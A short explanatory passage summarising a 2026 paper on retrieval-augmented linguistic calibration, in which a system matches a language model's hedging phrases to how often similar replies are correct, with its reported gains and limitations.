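*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how confident a reply sounds and compares this with how often replies that sound that way are correct. The system then looks up hedging phrases that convey the right amount of confidence, and a language model rewrites the reply with them. One reader might take "may help" to mean a 30 per cent chance and another a 60 per cent chance, so the system records a range for each phrase instead of a single figure.

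This improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on three question-answering tests. The researchers used language models to judge how confident each phrase sounds, so people might interpret the rewritten replies differently. The system also has to learn from replies already marked right or wrong. For magnesium and sleep, a developer would first have to decide whether "it may help a little" was correct.
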